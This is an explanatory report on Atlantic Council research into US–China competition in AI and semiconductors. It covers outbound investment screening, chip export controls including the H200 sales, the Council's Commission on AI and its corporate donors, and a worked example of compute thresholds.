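# The Atlantic Council on US–China Competition in AI and Technology

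## The Atlantic Council's centers and the policies they study

The Atlantic Council is a think tank in Washington, DC, that publishes research on foreign policy, economics and security and brings officials, executives and scholars together to discuss them. Part of its work concerns competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductors, the chips that AI runs on. Its authors have written about how much the US government should restrict American investment in Chinese technology companies, which chips American firms may sell to China, and what the United States should do at home and with its allies to keep its lead.

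The Council dates from the Cold War. In July 1961, weeks before the Berlin Wall went up, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked a group of statesmen to create a single independent voice in support of the alliance between the United States and Europe. In *The Atlantic Council at 65, the US at 250*, Rogers and Council president Frederick Kempe trace to that meeting the organization's view that American leadership is strongest when allies share in it. The Council began working on China much later and sent its first delegation there only in 2025.

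### Four centers and five authors

The Global China Hub studies what Beijing does abroad and how other governments might respond. The Atlantic Council's *Global China Hub* page lists three challenges that the Hub wants to meet with allies, including China's "drive to dominate emerging technologies". Melanie Hart, who directs the Hub, came from the State Department. According to her Atlantic Council profile, she developed the semiconductor strategy there for an international fund under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes chipmaking in the United States. Hanna Dohmen, who writes on export controls, is a nonresident fellow of the Hub, which means that she has a title at the Council but works elsewhere, in her case at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

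The GeoEconomics Center works on economics and finance as tools of foreign policy. It formally launched in December 2020, according to the Atlantic Council's *GeoEconomics Center* page. Its Economic Statecraft Initiative covers export controls and investment security. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a nonresident senior fellow at the center, is the Council's main author on investment screening. She teaches at Indiana University and analyzed foreign investment cases at the State Department in 2019–2020, according to her Atlantic Council profile.

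The Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security covers military questions, and its Forward Defense program studies defense policy and the military uses of new technology. The Atlantic Council claims in its latest annual report that a Forward Defense commission on software in warfare helped shape Pentagon policy. Owen Daniels, who writes on AI competition, is a nonresident senior fellow in the program. Like Dohmen, he works mainly at CSET, so two of the five authors most relevant to this report share an outside employer.

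The GeoTech Center deals with technology and data. It is one of five groups in the Council's Technology Programs, which Tess deBlanc-Knowles oversees. Her Atlantic Council profile lists earlier AI policy posts at the National Science Foundation, the White House and, before those, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Hart, Danzman and deBlanc-Knowles have all worked in the federal government on the kinds of policy they now write about. That experience gives them knowledge few outsiders have, but it may also make them readier to think a well-designed government program will work.

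### Stopping goods and stopping money

Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. Some rules cover specific items, such as chips above a certain performance, which need a license to be sent anywhere in China. Other rules apply to buyers on the Entity List, the US Department of Commerce's list of foreign companies, organizations and people that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a license to supply them. Controls also cover sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States, which the Atlantic Council's *Economic Statecraft Lexicon* defines as a "deemed export". For example, an American company may need a license to show controlled designs to a foreign engineer in its California office.

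Under outbound investment screening, a government reviews, prohibits or requires reporting of investments that its own residents and firms make abroad. The older practice of inbound screening covers foreigners' purchases of domestic companies.

An American venture capital fund that buys a stake in a Chinese chip-design start-up might also send a partner to sit on the board, help to recruit engineers and introduce customers. The start-up would gain money and expertise even though no American chip, and perhaps no controlled blueprint, had crossed a border. *Sand in the Silicon* (2022), written for the Atlantic Council by Danzman and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, examines this gap in export controls. The paper recommends that the government concentrate on "smart money" rather than screen all US investment in China, where US firms then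 had $118 billion invested. It uses the term for capital, and the expertise that comes with it, that could help China develop for itself technology that the United States would control if it were American.

The two tools overlap slightly. Export control law already forbids Americans to support a foreign military intelligence service, and "support" includes financing, as Danzman and Kilcrease pointed out. But export controls did not restrict ordinary investments in ordinary Chinese technology companies.

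Chips matter because training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve its predictions of text. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200, do many of these calculations at once. The processing power available to train or run models is called compute. The amount developers use for training has doubled about every six months since 2012, according to *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the final report of the Atlantic Council's Commission on AI. The report also cites a Stanford estimate that academics with any access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands.

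Chips are also easier to control than training methods, which can be emailed across a border, because chips are physical objects and very few firms can make the best ones. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Dohmen, 2025) describes US controls on both the advanced chips that developers use to build AI models and the equipment used to manufacture those chips. Without the equipment controls, China could more easily make the chips it could not buy. The Biden administration updated these rules every year from 2022 to 2024.

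Aggregate compute, the total processing power available to a country's firms and government, matters as well as the quality of each chip. A country with weaker chips can make up some of the difference by running more of them.

Danzman and Kilcrease thought that investment controls could slow China's development of its own technology but not stop it, and Dohmen thought the same of export controls. In both cases, the delay is useful only if American companies and laboratories use the time to move ahead.

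### Whose views are they?

The Atlantic Council states in its *Intellectual Independence Policy* that it takes no positions on particular matters and that its publications always represent the views of their authors. News stories often attribute papers to "the Atlantic Council", which is strictly incorrect. *Sand in the Silicon*, for example, represents the views of Danzman and Kilcrease, and their colleagues are free to disagree with it.

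Testimony by the Council's experts can be less closely tied to the institution, and may not be a Council publication at all. When Dohmen testified in February 2025 before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, she gave both her titles but added a footnote saying that her opinions were not those of CSET or the Council. A week earlier, Hart had testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as the Hub's senior director (*China's Malign Influence at Home and Abroad*, 2025). Danzman gave the U.S.-China commission a written statement in May 2024. The commission's record, *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024), lists her under Indiana University and does not mention the Council beside her name.

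The Council's website also carries many short pieces. Its "Dispatches" are comments on current events by named staff and fellows. They are useful for a first reaction but offer much less evidence than a report. "In the News" items announce work published elsewhere. For example, the Atlantic Council's *Daniels published in RAND on AI competition between the US and China* (2026) announces a policy paper that Daniels wrote for the RAND Corporation, a separate research organization, so it would be a mistake to cite the paper as the Atlantic Council's.

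The report of the Commission on AI comes closer than anything else here to an institutional statement, because the Commission carried the Council's name, Kempe sat on it, and Council staff wrote the report. Yet the Atlantic Council asks readers to treat the findings as the product of collective deliberation and not to attribute them to any individual commissioner or institution. On its page *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, the Council also warns against reading the findings as an endorsement by all the commissioners or their employers. This is common practice for such bodies, but it means that no company on the Commission has to defend a recommendation that turns out badly. The safest description is "the Commission recommended", with the chapter's authors named where they matter.

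### The Commission on AI

The Atlantic Council (2025) announced the Commission on November 5, 2025, as the second version of a GeoTech Commission that had covered a broader subject from 2021 to 2023. The new commission covered innovation, talent, governance, supply chains, energy and alliances. Two senators and two representatives, evenly split between the parties, served as honorary co-chairs. The working co-chairs were Ron Ash, chief executive of Accenture Federal Services, and Kemba Walden, a member of the Council's board who heads the Paladin Global Institute.

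Members met over eight months and were briefed by outside experts, whom they also consulted. Council staff and contributors drafted the chapters. DeBlanc-Knowles co-wrote three of them, including the overall findings, and Sara Ann Brackett wrote the supply chain chapter, which covers chips. The Commission called its recommendations "directional rather than prescriptive", so they are more likely to state aims than to offer draft rules.

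Besides the four legislators, the final report lists 21 members, including the two co-chairs and the executive director. Fourteen came from technology or engineering companies, four from the Council's own staff and board, and one each from a law firm, a consultancy and the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation. In the introduction, the Atlantic Council describes the Commission as bringing together leaders from government, industry and academia, but none of the 21 is listed with a university. Several of the company members, such as Nvidia's vice president of external affairs and a director of public policy at Meta, had jobs presenting their employer's case to governments.

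### Donors and independence

Some of these companies also give the Council money. The Council's latest donor list, the *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026), covers cash support during 2025 and sorts donors into brackets.

| Company | Commission member and post when the Commission began | Support for the Council in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Dave Levy, vice president for worldwide public sector | $500,000–$999,999 |
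| Google | Markham Erickson, vice president for government affairs and public policy | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Accenture | Ron Ash, chief executive of Accenture Federal Services (co-chair) | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Microsoft | Amanda Craig Deckard, general manager, Office of Responsible AI | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Meta | Molly Montgomery, director of public policy | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Snowflake | Sridhar Ramaswamy, chief executive | $100,000–$249,999 |
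| Nvidia | Ned Finkle, vice president of external affairs | $50,000–$99,999 |
| AMD | Thomas Zacharia, senior vice president for technology partnerships and public policy | Not listed by name |
| Anthropic | Sarah Heck, head of external affairs | Not listed by name |

Amazon.com appears separately, at $100,000 to $249,999. With that included, the companies in the table gave between $1.45 million and $3.1 million that year.

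They are a small part of a long and mixed list of donors. Those giving $1 million or more include the US Departments of Defense and State, the embassy of the United Arab Emirates and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, gave between $250,000 and $499,999 through its representative office in Washington. Some grants pay for a particular project. In September 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York made a grant for the Global China Hub to take American experts to meet Chinese technology firms and think tanks, according to the foundation's page *Atlantic Council of the United States, Inc*.

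Critics were asking what such money buys well before the Commission existed. In September 2014, The New York Times published an investigation of foreign governments' gifts to Washington think tanks, in which one critic feared that readers were getting a true but incomplete story. Kempe replied for the Council, "Our currency is our credibility." The Human Rights Foundation's *A Known Unknown* later put the Council's income from foreign governments at more than $20 million over six years.

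The Commission raises concerns about companies rather than governments. Nvidia and AMD sell chips that export controls can keep out of China. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out compute, and several members' employers build models that compete with Chinese ones. People from these firms advised Washington on rules that affect the firms' revenue, through an organization that some of the firms support. The firms' interests conflict to a degree, since a chipmaker loses sales when controls tighten, while a model developer may gain if its Chinese rivals run short of compute.

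The Council says that donors do not control its work. Every donor to a sponsored project must accept the Council's independent control of the project's content and conclusions, and for any gift of $250 or more, the Council puts this condition in a written acceptance letter. Money from foreign governments goes through an additional review, which the Council set up partly to comply with the law on foreign agents. The Council publishes a list of its donors each year but lets some individuals remain anonymous, including five on the 2025 list who gave $250,000 or more.

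These rules sensibly protect against a donor who wants to edit a draft. They do less about which subjects attract funding, or about what an author leaves out without being asked. They also fit the Commission rather badly. The Atlantic Council thanks the commissioners in the report's acknowledgments as people "whose guidance shaped this report", so a company with no say over the text as a donor had some influence as a member. The Council was open about this, and bringing industry into the discussion was one of the Commission's purposes.

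None of this shows that funding determined any of the conclusions. The donor list does not link the companies' gifts to the Commission, and AMD and Anthropic had seats on the Commission but are not on the list. The conflict of interest is clearest on chip exports, where the Commission asked for "calibrated" controls, a word that both a chipmaker and an advocate of strict limits could accept.

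## Screening US investment in Chinese technology, from 2022 onward

At the start of 2022, the US government could stop a Chinese company from buying an American chip designer, but it had no general power to review an American fund's investment in a Chinese chip designer. Foreign purchases were reviewed by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that can recommend blocking a deal on national security grounds. CFIUS could review American investment abroad only in a few cases, such as when an American company put part of its business into a foreign-controlled joint venture.

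Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn had drafted a bill to create another committee that would review moves of critical supply chains to countries such as China. Panelists at an Atlantic Council event that January disagreed about it. Jeffrey Fiedler, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, thought the government could not rely on companies to consider national security. Ben Joseloff, a former CFIUS lawyer at the Treasury, preferred to adjust existing powers. Clay Lowery, who once ran the CFIUS process, expected vague rules that would leave investors uncertain and make American companies less competitive. Danzman liked the bill's plans for collecting data but worried about requiring firms to go to the government whenever they moved part of their business abroad.

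### The design in *Sand in the Silicon*

Congress left the screening proposal out of the CHIPS and Science Act, and Danzman and Kilcrease published their own design in September 2022. They considered whether US investment might finance human rights abuses, weaken American supply chains or help China develop its own sensitive technology, and they thought a new screening system suited only the last of these harms. For human rights, the government already had a sanctions list of Chinese military and surveillance companies whose public shares Americans may not trade. For supply chains, blocking an American factory in China would not make the same factory profitable at home. They also cited a survey in which 83 percent of US firms with investments in China had invested there to serve the local market. Technology was different because export controls did not cover the expertise that comes with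 an investment, such as experience running a chip plant.

Danzman and Kilcrease proposed starting with twelve to eighteen months of mostly gathering information. American investors would have to notify the government when they bought even a small passive stake in a Chinese company that was on the Entity List, made anything on the US export control lists, or worked in a field on the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies. A notice would not give officials any new power to stop the deal, but the government would ban investment in Chinese companies making military and space items that fall under the US arms embargo on China. It would also extend the sanctions list to more companies and to unlisted shares, so that a venture capital fund would have to worry about whether it could ever sell its stake.

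In the next phase, officials would review investments in Chinese semiconductor companies one by one. They would review only "smart money", which the paper defined here as investments that came with control, a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to unpublished technical information. Officials could approve a deal, attach conditions or block it. They would normally block it if the Chinese company's technology matched an item that the United States controls for national security reasons.

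Screening might extend to AI later. Chips have customs and industry codes, so their makers are fairly easy to identify, but AI fits no existing classification. Danzman and Kilcrease were right to expect this to cause trouble, and the Treasury has since defined a covered AI company in two very different ways.

They wanted the Treasury to run the system because it already oversaw CFIUS and financial sanctions. They proposed a separate office within the Treasury because CFIUS was overstretched. The president could start the system under existing emergency powers, although a law would give it a firmer basis.

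They also expected the controls to fail if the United States acted alone, because multinational investors could route money through other countries. South Korea and Taiwan already had limited controls and Japan was willing to talk, but Europe would be harder to persuade. *Transatlantic Economic Statecraft* (Donovan, Nikoladze and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain why. It compares American and European sanctions and export controls, but the differences matter for investment too. The US executive branch can choose targets under powers that Congress has already granted. In the European Union, all 27 member states must agree on a sanction, and national authorities then enforce it unevenly. The EU also avoids export controls aimed at particular countries, while Britain's system is closer to the American one. A European screening rule aimed at China would probably meet the same reluctance. By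 January 2024, the European Commission had only proposed to monitor outbound investment and consider whether it needed controls.

### How much American money was involved?

The best argument for starting with notices was that nobody knew exactly how much American money was going into sensitive Chinese technology. In Senate testimony that September, published as *Bauerle Danzman testifies to the Senate Banking Committee on examining outbound investment* (2023), Danzman said China accounted for about 1.8 percent of US direct investment abroad. American venture capital funds had put about $60 billion into Chinese start-ups since 2010. But these totals mix harmless investments, such as a theme park, with dangerous ones, such as a chip laboratory.

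Danzman's *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) had better data, mainly from PitchBook, a company that tracks private deals. US investment in China through venture capital, private equity and acquisitions peaked in 2018, and the 2023 total was 30 percent of the 2021 figure. Danzman thought the likely causes were US policy and the Chinese government's crackdown on its own technology companies. Investors from other countries were also pulling back. Foreign companies' announced spending on new facilities in China fell from roughly $120 billion in 2018 to under $20 billion in 2022.

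In the fields that the government planned to regulate, nearly all the American money was venture capital, and most of it went to semiconductor companies. The other fields, including AI and quantum computing, together received about $700 million in 2020. Americans were still the main foreign investors in these fields. The figures come from PitchBook, which finds deals through filings, news and press releases, so the true amounts may be higher. Danzman concluded that the problem was modest but real, because even a small investment can bring valuable expertise to an important company.

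By then Danzman no longer supported reviewing deals one by one. CFIUS can demand information from an American company that a foreigner wants to buy, but US officials know much less about a company in Shenzhen and have little power over it. She therefore supported the Treasury's plan to publish criteria for which deals investors must report and which are prohibited.

Danzman also found gaps in the plan. Its test was based on formal rights, such as control or a board seat, although influence in China is often informal. She proposed covering any deal in which the investor also provided benefits such as management expertise. An exemption for routine transfers within a company might have let an American firm expand a Chinese subsidiary without limit. A Chinese company could also change direction after the investment. Her example was a facial recognition firm that plans to sell to businesses but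 later sells to the police.

### From executive order to law

The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) traces the new controls to an order President Biden issued on August 9, 2023. The order named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern and covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury published its final rule in November 2024, and the rule has been in force since January 2, 2025.

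The rule resembles the 2022 design in that the Treasury runs it, it concentrates on technology, and it began under emergency powers. These similarities do not show that the paper caused them, since many people were proposing similar things. Unlike the 2022 design, the rule covered AI from the start and banned some chip investments outright instead of reviewing them. It also requires notices only for certain chip and AI deals, so the government never carried out the broad survey that Danzman and Kilcrease wanted it to do first.

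The Treasury received about 100 notices in the first 21 months, or fewer than five a month. Perhaps there was little American investment left to report, or the rule deterred investors, or some of them failed to report. The number of notices alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The Treasury says it has been monitoring possible violations.

On December 18, 2025, Congress put the program into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defense bill. A later president could have revoked Biden's order, but only Congress can repeal the act. The Treasury's announcement, reprinted as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), lists the five sectors in the law: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. The Treasury may add others. According to Wiseman and Tang's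 *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), the law also extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed new rules that go much further than the old ones. Americans could no longer invest in a covered company that develops any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal calls these "super intelligence" systems, but the term covers ordinary AI too. The proposal would also ban many biotechnology investments, and it would turn a notifiable deal into a prohibited one if the Chinese company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. This use of the list is close to Danzman's advice to supplement sector rules with lists, but a ban covering all AI companies is much broader than the narrow sectors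 she recommended.

In Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Reva Goujon and Juliana Bouchaud write that the Treasury dropped its measure of training compute because AI is advancing too fast for one benchmark to identify the advanced models. The new definition covers agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. The Treasury would also consider where a company mainly does business, regardless of its official headquarters. Officials had struggled to justify reviewing the American fund Benchmark's investment in Manus AI, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore.

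Comments on the proposal close on December 7, 2026, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. Until the new rule takes effect, the 2025 thresholds apply.

### A worked example

Suppose that an American venture capital fund buys a 10 percent stake and a board seat in a private company in Beijing that trains a large language model. The fund needs to know how many arithmetic operations the training takes. A common estimate is

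operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text that it learns from.

Under the current rule, the fund may not invest if the company develops a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The limit is 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary. The fund may invest but must notify the Treasury if the model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and doesn't exceed the limit. The table assumes an ordinary text model with no military, surveillance or other use that the rule singles out.

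| Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Rule in force since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Free | Prohibited |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Intended use and training data can change these answers. If the company intends its 7-billion-parameter model for military use, the fund cannot legally invest, however little compute the training took. If the 70-billion-parameter model was trained mainly on DNA sequences, it would exceed the lower compute limit, and that deal would be illegal too.

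The fund can do the calculation easily once it has the figures, but it has to get them from the Chinese company. Danzman warned the Senate in 2022 that Beijing might forbid companies to hand over sensitive technical information for a US review, and it could block the release of these figures too. The proposed ban would avoid this problem because the fund would need to know only whether the company develops AI.

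Wiseman and Tang report that the new rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. But Radar Digital's *US broadens proposal for a veto on AI investments in China* (2026) describes the exception for smaller investments as covering only notices, in which case even a $40,000 stake in an AI developer would be illegal.

### Too narrow, or too costly?

Some critics want to remove all American money from China, including ordinary shareholdings. Danzman replied in 2024 that this might be "symbolically satisfying" but would do little to slow Chinese technology. If Americans sell their shares, others can buy them, and stock markets outside the United States were worth about $62.8 trillion. A venture investor's advice and contacts are harder to replace. The October proposal partly keeps this distinction by still excluding stock purchases.

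The reply is convincing about passive investment, but it does not show that restricting active investors has slowed China, and none of the figures above measure that. American investment had already fallen by 70 percent in two years before the rule began, which left less for it to stop. The critics also have a point about thresholds, because a fixed compute limit will catch fewer of the models it was meant for if developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

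Lowery made the opposite objection at the January 2022 event. He said that American companies work with people all over the world on new technology, and that not all the smart people are in the United States. A unilateral ban could cut Americans off from good ideas that their competitors could still get. The new biotechnology rules have revived this worry. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury is concerned about American drug companies losing access to Chinese research that European firms could still use.

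Danzman agreed with much of this. She told the Senate that the United States has power over Chinese companies partly because they depend on American technology, and that broad restrictions would push them to develop their own. She recommended keeping the rules narrow and working with allies. She was more doubtful that investors can steer a Chinese company away from harmful work. In her facial recognition example, an American with a minority stake could not stop the company from selling to the government.

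Washington could also lose information if the Treasury bans investment in every Chinese AI developer. Danzman and Kilcrease wanted notices because officials knew so little about American investment in China. The 2025 rule produces some notices for AI, but most of them would stop under such a ban.

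## Chip export controls, from 2023 to the Nvidia inquiry of late 2026

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department barred American companies from selling China the chips that train large AI models. The ban covered any AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). The rules also stopped sales of equipment for making advanced chips and further restricted foreign factories that used such equipment to make chips for Chinese customers. They prohibited US citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China, and hundreds of engineers suddenly left their jobs at Chinese chipmakers.

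Three weeks earlier, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had explained the change in policy. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large a lead as possible".

### What Mark and Roberts expected

In the Atlantic Council's *United States–China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023), Jeremy Mark, a former International Monetary Fund official, and Dexter Tiff Roberts, a former Beijing correspondent, thought limits on the most advanced chips were "fully justified" but worried about the cost to American companies and allies.

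Before the controls, the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research made about a third of their equipment sales in China. Samsung made 40 percent of its flash memory in the Chinese city of Xian, and its South Korean rival SK Hynix made half of its main memory product in Wuxi. Both needed American equipment and had only one-year waivers from the new rules. The US Chamber of Commerce had estimated that losing all chip sales to China would cost American companies $83 billion a year, including $12 billion for research. If allies did not adopt similar rules, their companies could take over the lost business.

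China had some power of its own because its plants package and test many chips made elsewhere, including in the United States. Mark and Roberts also thought trade could restrain Beijing politically. They therefore recommended "carefully calibrated restrictions" instead of blanket bans, and more consultation with allies before Washington acted.

They correctly predicted more export controls and new limits on American investment in China. They also noticed that American companies were already designing chips for China that fell just within the export limits, as Nvidia later did with the H20.

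They were too pessimistic about allies, at least at first. Japan and the Netherlands did restrict their chipmaking equipment, and by 2025 Dohmen considered the equipment controls more effective than those on chips. Nvidia also avoided the loss of scale they feared. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, twice as many as the year before. Demand elsewhere evidently made up for the lost Chinese sales, although this doesn't show how the equipment makers or the Korean companies fared.

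Mark and Roberts expected pressure for tighter rules to continue. They did not foresee that a president would allow sales of restricted chips in return for a share of the revenue.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Dohmen addressed this question in her February 2025 testimony, speaking only for herself. Her answer depended on whether the goal was to slow China's military or its AI industry.

She expected the controls to have little effect on China's military. Most weapons use older chips that the controls don't cover, and AI that recognizes objects in images needs less compute than a large language model. For its other needs, the military could combine weaker imported chips, Chinese chips and smuggled ones. The controls might make this more expensive, but Beijing has usually been willing to pay.

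The effect on the AI industry could be larger, but Dohmen thought it was too early to judge. Chinese companies had stockpiled American chips that would probably last a few years. After that, she expected demand to outgrow Chinese production, as long as more compute kept producing better models. Chinese factories could make fairly advanced chips, but a high proportion were defective, and the factories still depended on foreign equipment. They had stockpiled this equipment too, so the controls on it would also take time to work.

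Dohmen saw two ways the policy could fail. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained an advanced model on limited hardware, and others might copy its methods. The controls also helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry for years, but Chinese companies preferred foreign products, which were better. Once they could no longer buy those, they bought from Chinese suppliers, who could spend the money on research.

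Later evidence mostly supports her forecast of a growing shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations compared the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Those plans could change, but DeepSeek also said in December 2025 that access to compute was its biggest constraint.

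Dohmen also recommended that Congress require the Commerce Department to state the purpose of each new control, plan for China's likely response and check the results.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's rules, as Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recounts. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would ban sales of the chip to China, but it reversed that decision in July. In August, news emerged that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales, an arrangement that Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) criticized. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns.

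On December 8, Trump approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 but is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump did not approve.

The formal rule followed on January 13, 2026. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, explains how it works. Officials consider each export license separately. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. Exporters must certify that the chips will not reach military users and that the sales will not delay American orders. Each chip must also pass through an American testing laboratory, which lets the government charge its 25 percent as an import tariff and perhaps avoid the constitutional ban on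 taxing exports.

Beijing's response was again unclear. Chinese customs officials reportedly said that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told companies not to buy them "unless necessary" and discussed exceptions for research.

Washington also tightened one part of its policy in 2026 by restricting sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies operating outside mainland China. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Demystifying America's Chips War With China* defends the decision, arguing that a Chinese company should not be able to buy through a foreign subsidiary what it cannot buy at home.

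### DeBlanc-Knowles on aggregate compute

In the week of Trump's announcement, deBlanc-Knowles argued against the H200 sales in the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* (2025). In her view, compute was the one real advantage the United States still had. China had strong models, talented researchers and plenty of data, and it generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States. But the United States had 74 percent of the world's AI computing power in mid-2025, compared with China's 14 percent.

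Chinese companies could connect large numbers of H200s to match a cluster of Blackwell chips, although at a higher cost. They already did this with weaker Chinese chips. They could use the extra compute to train better models and to sell cloud services abroad in competition with American companies. DeBlanc-Knowles expected them to drop Nvidia once Chinese factories caught up, so they would have the H200 for the years when they were most short of chips.

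The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation. This makes it less important that, as some of the administration's supporters pointed out, the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

### How much would the sales add?

The effect depends on how many H200s China buys and how much compute it can produce itself. CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold two million H200s, about 85 percent of them for use in the United States. Half of that share gives the limit on exports to China:

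2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips.

AMD's comparable chip raises the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s.

CNAS estimated Chinese production in 2026 by averaging two forecasts, one of 300,000 Huawei 910C chips and the other of 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of a newer model. After adjusting for processing power, CNAS put the total at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, which implies that a 910C counts as about three-quarters of an H200.

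The Council on Foreign Relations also considered a much higher figure, two million Huawei chips. At the same conversion rate, these would equal at most 1.5 million H200s, because half would be a model with less processing power than the 910C. The Council's scenario for American exports was also higher, at three million H200s in 2026. It calculated that these would make up about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced that year, which implies a total output equal to roughly 33 million H200s.

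| H200s or equivalent sold to China in 2026 | Relative to Chinese output of 390,000 | Relative to Chinese output of 1.5 million | Relative to Nvidia's forecast output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because Beijing refuses them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 890,000, the January limit | 2.3 times | 0.6 times | 3% |
| 3 million | 7.7 times | 2 times | 9% |

China's compute gain in 2026 depends most on the number of chips sold. Even if Huawei produces far more than most analysts expect, three million H200s would triple that gain. If Beijing blocks the imports, Trump's decision adds no compute. Sales at the January limit would more than triple the gain if the CNAS production estimate is right, but the administration can change the rule or approve sales above the limit.

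The table supports only part of deBlanc-Knowles's argument. The sales could greatly increase China's compute, but 890,000 H200s is a small number compared with Nvidia's output, much of which goes to American buyers. CNAS acknowledges that the American lead would still grow if US compute kept tripling each year and exports to China stayed fixed.

The better reason for concern is that China could use the chips to train advanced models. The January limit would allow it to buy chips with about twice the capacity of the world's largest data center at the time, and nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in use at the end of 2025. CNAS considers that enough to train models as good as the leading American ones of early 2026. A country far behind in total compute can still have enough to train a few excellent models, particularly if it puts most of its chips in one place.

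### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that its absence from China helps Chinese chipmakers catch up, which would itself threaten national security, according to Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025). If Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Huawei has less money for research, and the next Chinese models run on American hardware. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that Huang was still arguing for sales in December 2026.

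The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) cites Beijing's response to the H20 as evidence for this view. China stopped its companies from buying the chip as soon as Washington allowed sales, so the American ban had been giving China what it wanted. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (2026) that the controls are creating the rival Washington fears.

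They are right that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, as Dohmen had told the commission. But Beijing's refusal of the H20 also counts against selling. A government that turns away American chips to protect its own industry is unlikely to let that industry decline because better American chips are available. *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that China set a goal of competing with American chips in 2015, years before the controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a policy of buying American chips while building a domestic industry. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, told the reporters Freifeld and Alper that the idea of keeping China dependent through H200 sales was "a delusion".

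Some Chinese commentators want to buy H200s to relieve the shortage, while others worry that Washington could later cut off the supply, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy*. Beijing had earlier refused the H20 and then got a better offer, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that this was probably why it refused.

For now, the argument about Huawei's revenue is also weak. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it could probably sell every chip it made even if Nvidia returned. It mainly lacks advanced equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need, and the United States controls exports of both. The argument would become stronger if Huawei overcame these shortages and had to compete for customers.

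### What are "calibrated" controls?

The Atlantic Council's Commission on AI, which included executives from Nvidia and AMD, published its report in 2026. The summary of the supply chain chapter calls for "calibrated export controls and expanded domestic manufacturing" to strengthen the hardware that AI depends on. The governance chapter recommends that Washington coordinate export controls with allies.

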